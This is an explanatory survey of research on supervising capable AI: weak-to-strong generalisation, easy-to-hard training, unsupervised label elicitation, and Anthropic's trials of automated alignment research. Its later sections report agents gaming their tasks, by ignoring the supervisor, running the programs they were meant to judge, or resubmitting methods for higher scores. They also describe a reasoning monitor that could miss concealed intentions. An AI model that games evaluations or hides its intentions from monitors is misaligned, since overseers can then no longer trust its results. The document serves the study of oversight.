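In the Arcadia study, choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable further difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using none. The Arcadia study used only 28 questions. Its selection was also milder than a full training run, so an unchanging critic may work only until the solver learns to get past it.

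All these training results come from tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible but wrong arguments may be much harder for a judge to detect when no definite answer exists. Even in mathematics, they found that a model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained on known answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

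## Learning from the tasks people can judge

Dividing up a task, adding a critic and staging a debate can all improve judgments of difficult work. A developer can also accept the judgments people can give and rely on the model to generalise from them. The training labels might be unreliable, reliable but limited to easy cases, or supplied by the model itself. This approach assumes that the model has already learned much of what its evaluators don't know, such as which leases a statute covers, so training only has to make it use that knowledge.

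### Weak supervisors and strong students

To test this on tasks with known answers, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human evaluator:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
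3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The result is the share of the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0. The PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 62%, one percentage point of noise in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

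Burns and colleagues worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
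| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning the student without labels first |

The last task matters most here because it is what a reward model does in RLHF. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would leave the student at 63%. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), one of the researchers, calls this result some evidence that RLHF will not scale once models are more capable than the people judging them. He adds that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. The experiment also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy on their scores.

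### When the student corrects its supervisor

Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels letters as legally sound or unsound and is right 60% of the time. If its mistakes are random, it labels 60% of sound letters and 40% of unsound letters "sound". A student that can tell the two kinds of letter apart could learn these rates, choose the more likely label for each kind and be right every time.

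But suppose the mistakes follow a rule, such as approving every letter that cites a statute. With enough data, the student can learn this rule too, and its PGR would then be zero.

Pretraining seems to make the first outcome more likely. A large model may already represent something close to "legally sound", while a small model's particular mistakes are harder to fit. In the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, despite having more capacity to learn them. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes two ways a student improves on its labels, by correcting wrong ones and by extending what it has learned to cases the labels cover poorly.

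Students still copied many of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, so they must have repeated some of its errors. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on these comparisons and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

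Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. If the student gives a 90% probability to "unsound" and the label says "sound", ordinary training lowers that probability and the added term raises it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term increased the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, perhaps because their confident predictions are less reliable.

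*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, since a student that answered at random would also disagree with its teacher without being more accurate. According to the analysis, too much training also makes the student overfit the weak labels.

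These experiments were easier in two ways than supervising a model that is more capable than people. First, such a model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may be able to predict what a person would approve as easily as it can work out what is true. The students had no comparable exposure to small models' mistakes. Second, the students' pretraining text contained examples of people doing similar tasks well, and knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to bring out.

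### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer can avoid wrong labels by using only labels that people are sure of. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as problems people can judge and trained reward models on solutions to those problems, using step-level supervision. They then used the reward models to score solutions to level 4 and 5 problems. They expected that a model could learn to check harder problems than it can learn to solve.

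The reward models helped in choosing among sampled solutions. In a *weighted vote*, each solution adds its reward to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, each with a reward of 0.2, and two give 15, each with a reward of 0.7. A plain vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.6.

A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems answered 52.5% of 500 test problems correctly with a weighted vote over 1,024 solutions. Models of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, got 43% to 46% with plain votes over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting also did better when the number of solutions was equal, and that its advantage was larger on hard problems.

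Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores gave a less impressive result. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on questions from all five levels. On hard questions, its only feedback came from the reward model.

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

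The overall score of 34.0% was slightly higher than the previous best for a model trained on all levels, 33.0%. But nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the model solved only about three more of them than before. A version of DPO that used only easy questions got the same three scores.

The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on separate problems from all five difficulty levels, which requires knowing the answers to the hard ones. A developer working on unsolved problems couldn't do this.

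They found some transfer in programming too. They used a reward model trained only on introductory problems to choose one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model for each problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% with a single attempt to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from 1% to 3%. The competition gain is only two problems out of 100.

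Both tests use harder versions of the same kind of task. An algebra step is right or wrong for much the same reasons at level 5 as at level 2. But training on one-paragraph letters would give a reward model no examples of the contradictions between distant sections that can occur in a ten-page legal argument.

### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels altogether. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. For examples x_i with labels y_i, it tries to maximise

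$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-(\text{number of contradictions}),$$

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. On its own, it can reward giving every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable. The second term prevents this by using simple rules, such as that A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

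Suppose the examples are these four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Labeling all four true produces two contradictions. Labeling only the second and fourth true produces none, and each of those labels makes the other more likely because both fit the model's concept of "harmless". Labeling only the first and third true also produces no contradictions, but the model assigns those labels a lower probability.

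Trying every combination would take far too long, so ICM builds up the labels step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

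The last rule lets the search move away from a poor early set of labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the finished labels and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on other labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
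| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog task comes closest to work that people can't judge, because human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. On this task, ICM did nearly as well as correct labels without using any.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of answers to train a reward model for a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the chatbot scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude Opus 4, with no human evaluation, so people might not find the two chatbots equally good.

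ICM can find only concepts that are already *salient* to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the poems contained no information about this person's taste and consistency could not reveal it. A developer who wants letters to landlords to follow an unusual house rule would have the same problem.

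A salient concept can also be the wrong one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods work by treating the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which sets of answers are likely, and coherence as the joint probability of the answers under that prior. Searching for coherent answers helps when training has made the correct answers the most probable. If a widespread misconception about leases is just as coherent, the search may settle on that instead. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles and check how the model interprets them.

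The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further open questions in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. One is whether consistency training could correct a model that starts out misaligned. Another is whether checking small groups of questions for consistency can ever ensure that all of a model's answers are consistent. For long tasks, such as advising on the design of an experiment, the model would first have to work out which other questions to check its answer against.

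### Automating alignment research

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, is itself hard for people to judge. Some developers hope to hand over much of it to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a trial of this on weak-to-strong supervision, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to raise the PGR of a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor.

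On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from fitting their methods to that test.

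Tests on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. One of the agents' leading methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

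The agents also tried to bypass the task. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Because the task had a clear purpose and a measurable result, the researchers could recognise these entries, and they disqualified them.

### Research that nobody can grade

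In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published by AISI in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research has no such result. They focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable successor.

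Their argument does not require the agents to sabotage anything. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, produce more work than people can check, or rely on arguments nobody can follow. In other fields, later experiments often expose such errors, but here the first clear sign could be harmful behaviour by a model already deployed.

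Correct papers can also lead to a false conclusion when taken together. Suppose a developer starts out thinking a new model is equally likely to be *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, or not. Ten papers each provide evidence favouring "not scheming" by three to one. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers carry no information in that case, the probability of scheming is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI agents will make such overlaps more common and harder to find because they share training data and often parameters.

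They see two ways to train agents for this work, and problems with both. Developers could train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better tests. But to check whether it did, they would have to grade the new designs, which they couldn't do in the first place. Developers could instead divide the work into parts, but some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that depend on one another.

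### What the August results measure

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger trial of automated research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

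The agents' score came from three to five public benchmarks per problem. On benchmark b, where a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed was

$$\text{closed}_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. PGR instead measures progress towards what the same model achieves with correct labels, which is usually less than a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, and failing to improve on even one benchmark gives zero. An automatic check rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

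By this measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so the most independent evidence comes from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In Petri's tests, the chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every problem. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

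The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. But the human figure is an average over all six, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

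They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Their monitor read the agents' reasoning, where the agents often stated their plan openly, so it might miss an agent that hid its intentions.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents had used this audit to choose between methods, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the tests on small models.

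These findings don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite to explain why they chose problems with existing benchmarks. Both groups accept that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They differ more on what they expect to follow. In its account of the April trial, Anthropic suggested that agents could find better weak-to-strong methods on measurable tasks, and that developers could then use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. Bowkis and colleagues consider that second step the unsolved problem, because nobody could confirm that the methods still worked on the fuzzier research.

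Much depends on whether people can judge alignment research better than they can produce it. Leike thinks they can, and suggests measuring oversight with planted flaws, as in the tests of AI critics. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar, where one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them. Such tests can measure how well reviewers find the kinds of error someone thought to plant, but not how well they find kinds nobody has thought of, which are the main worry.
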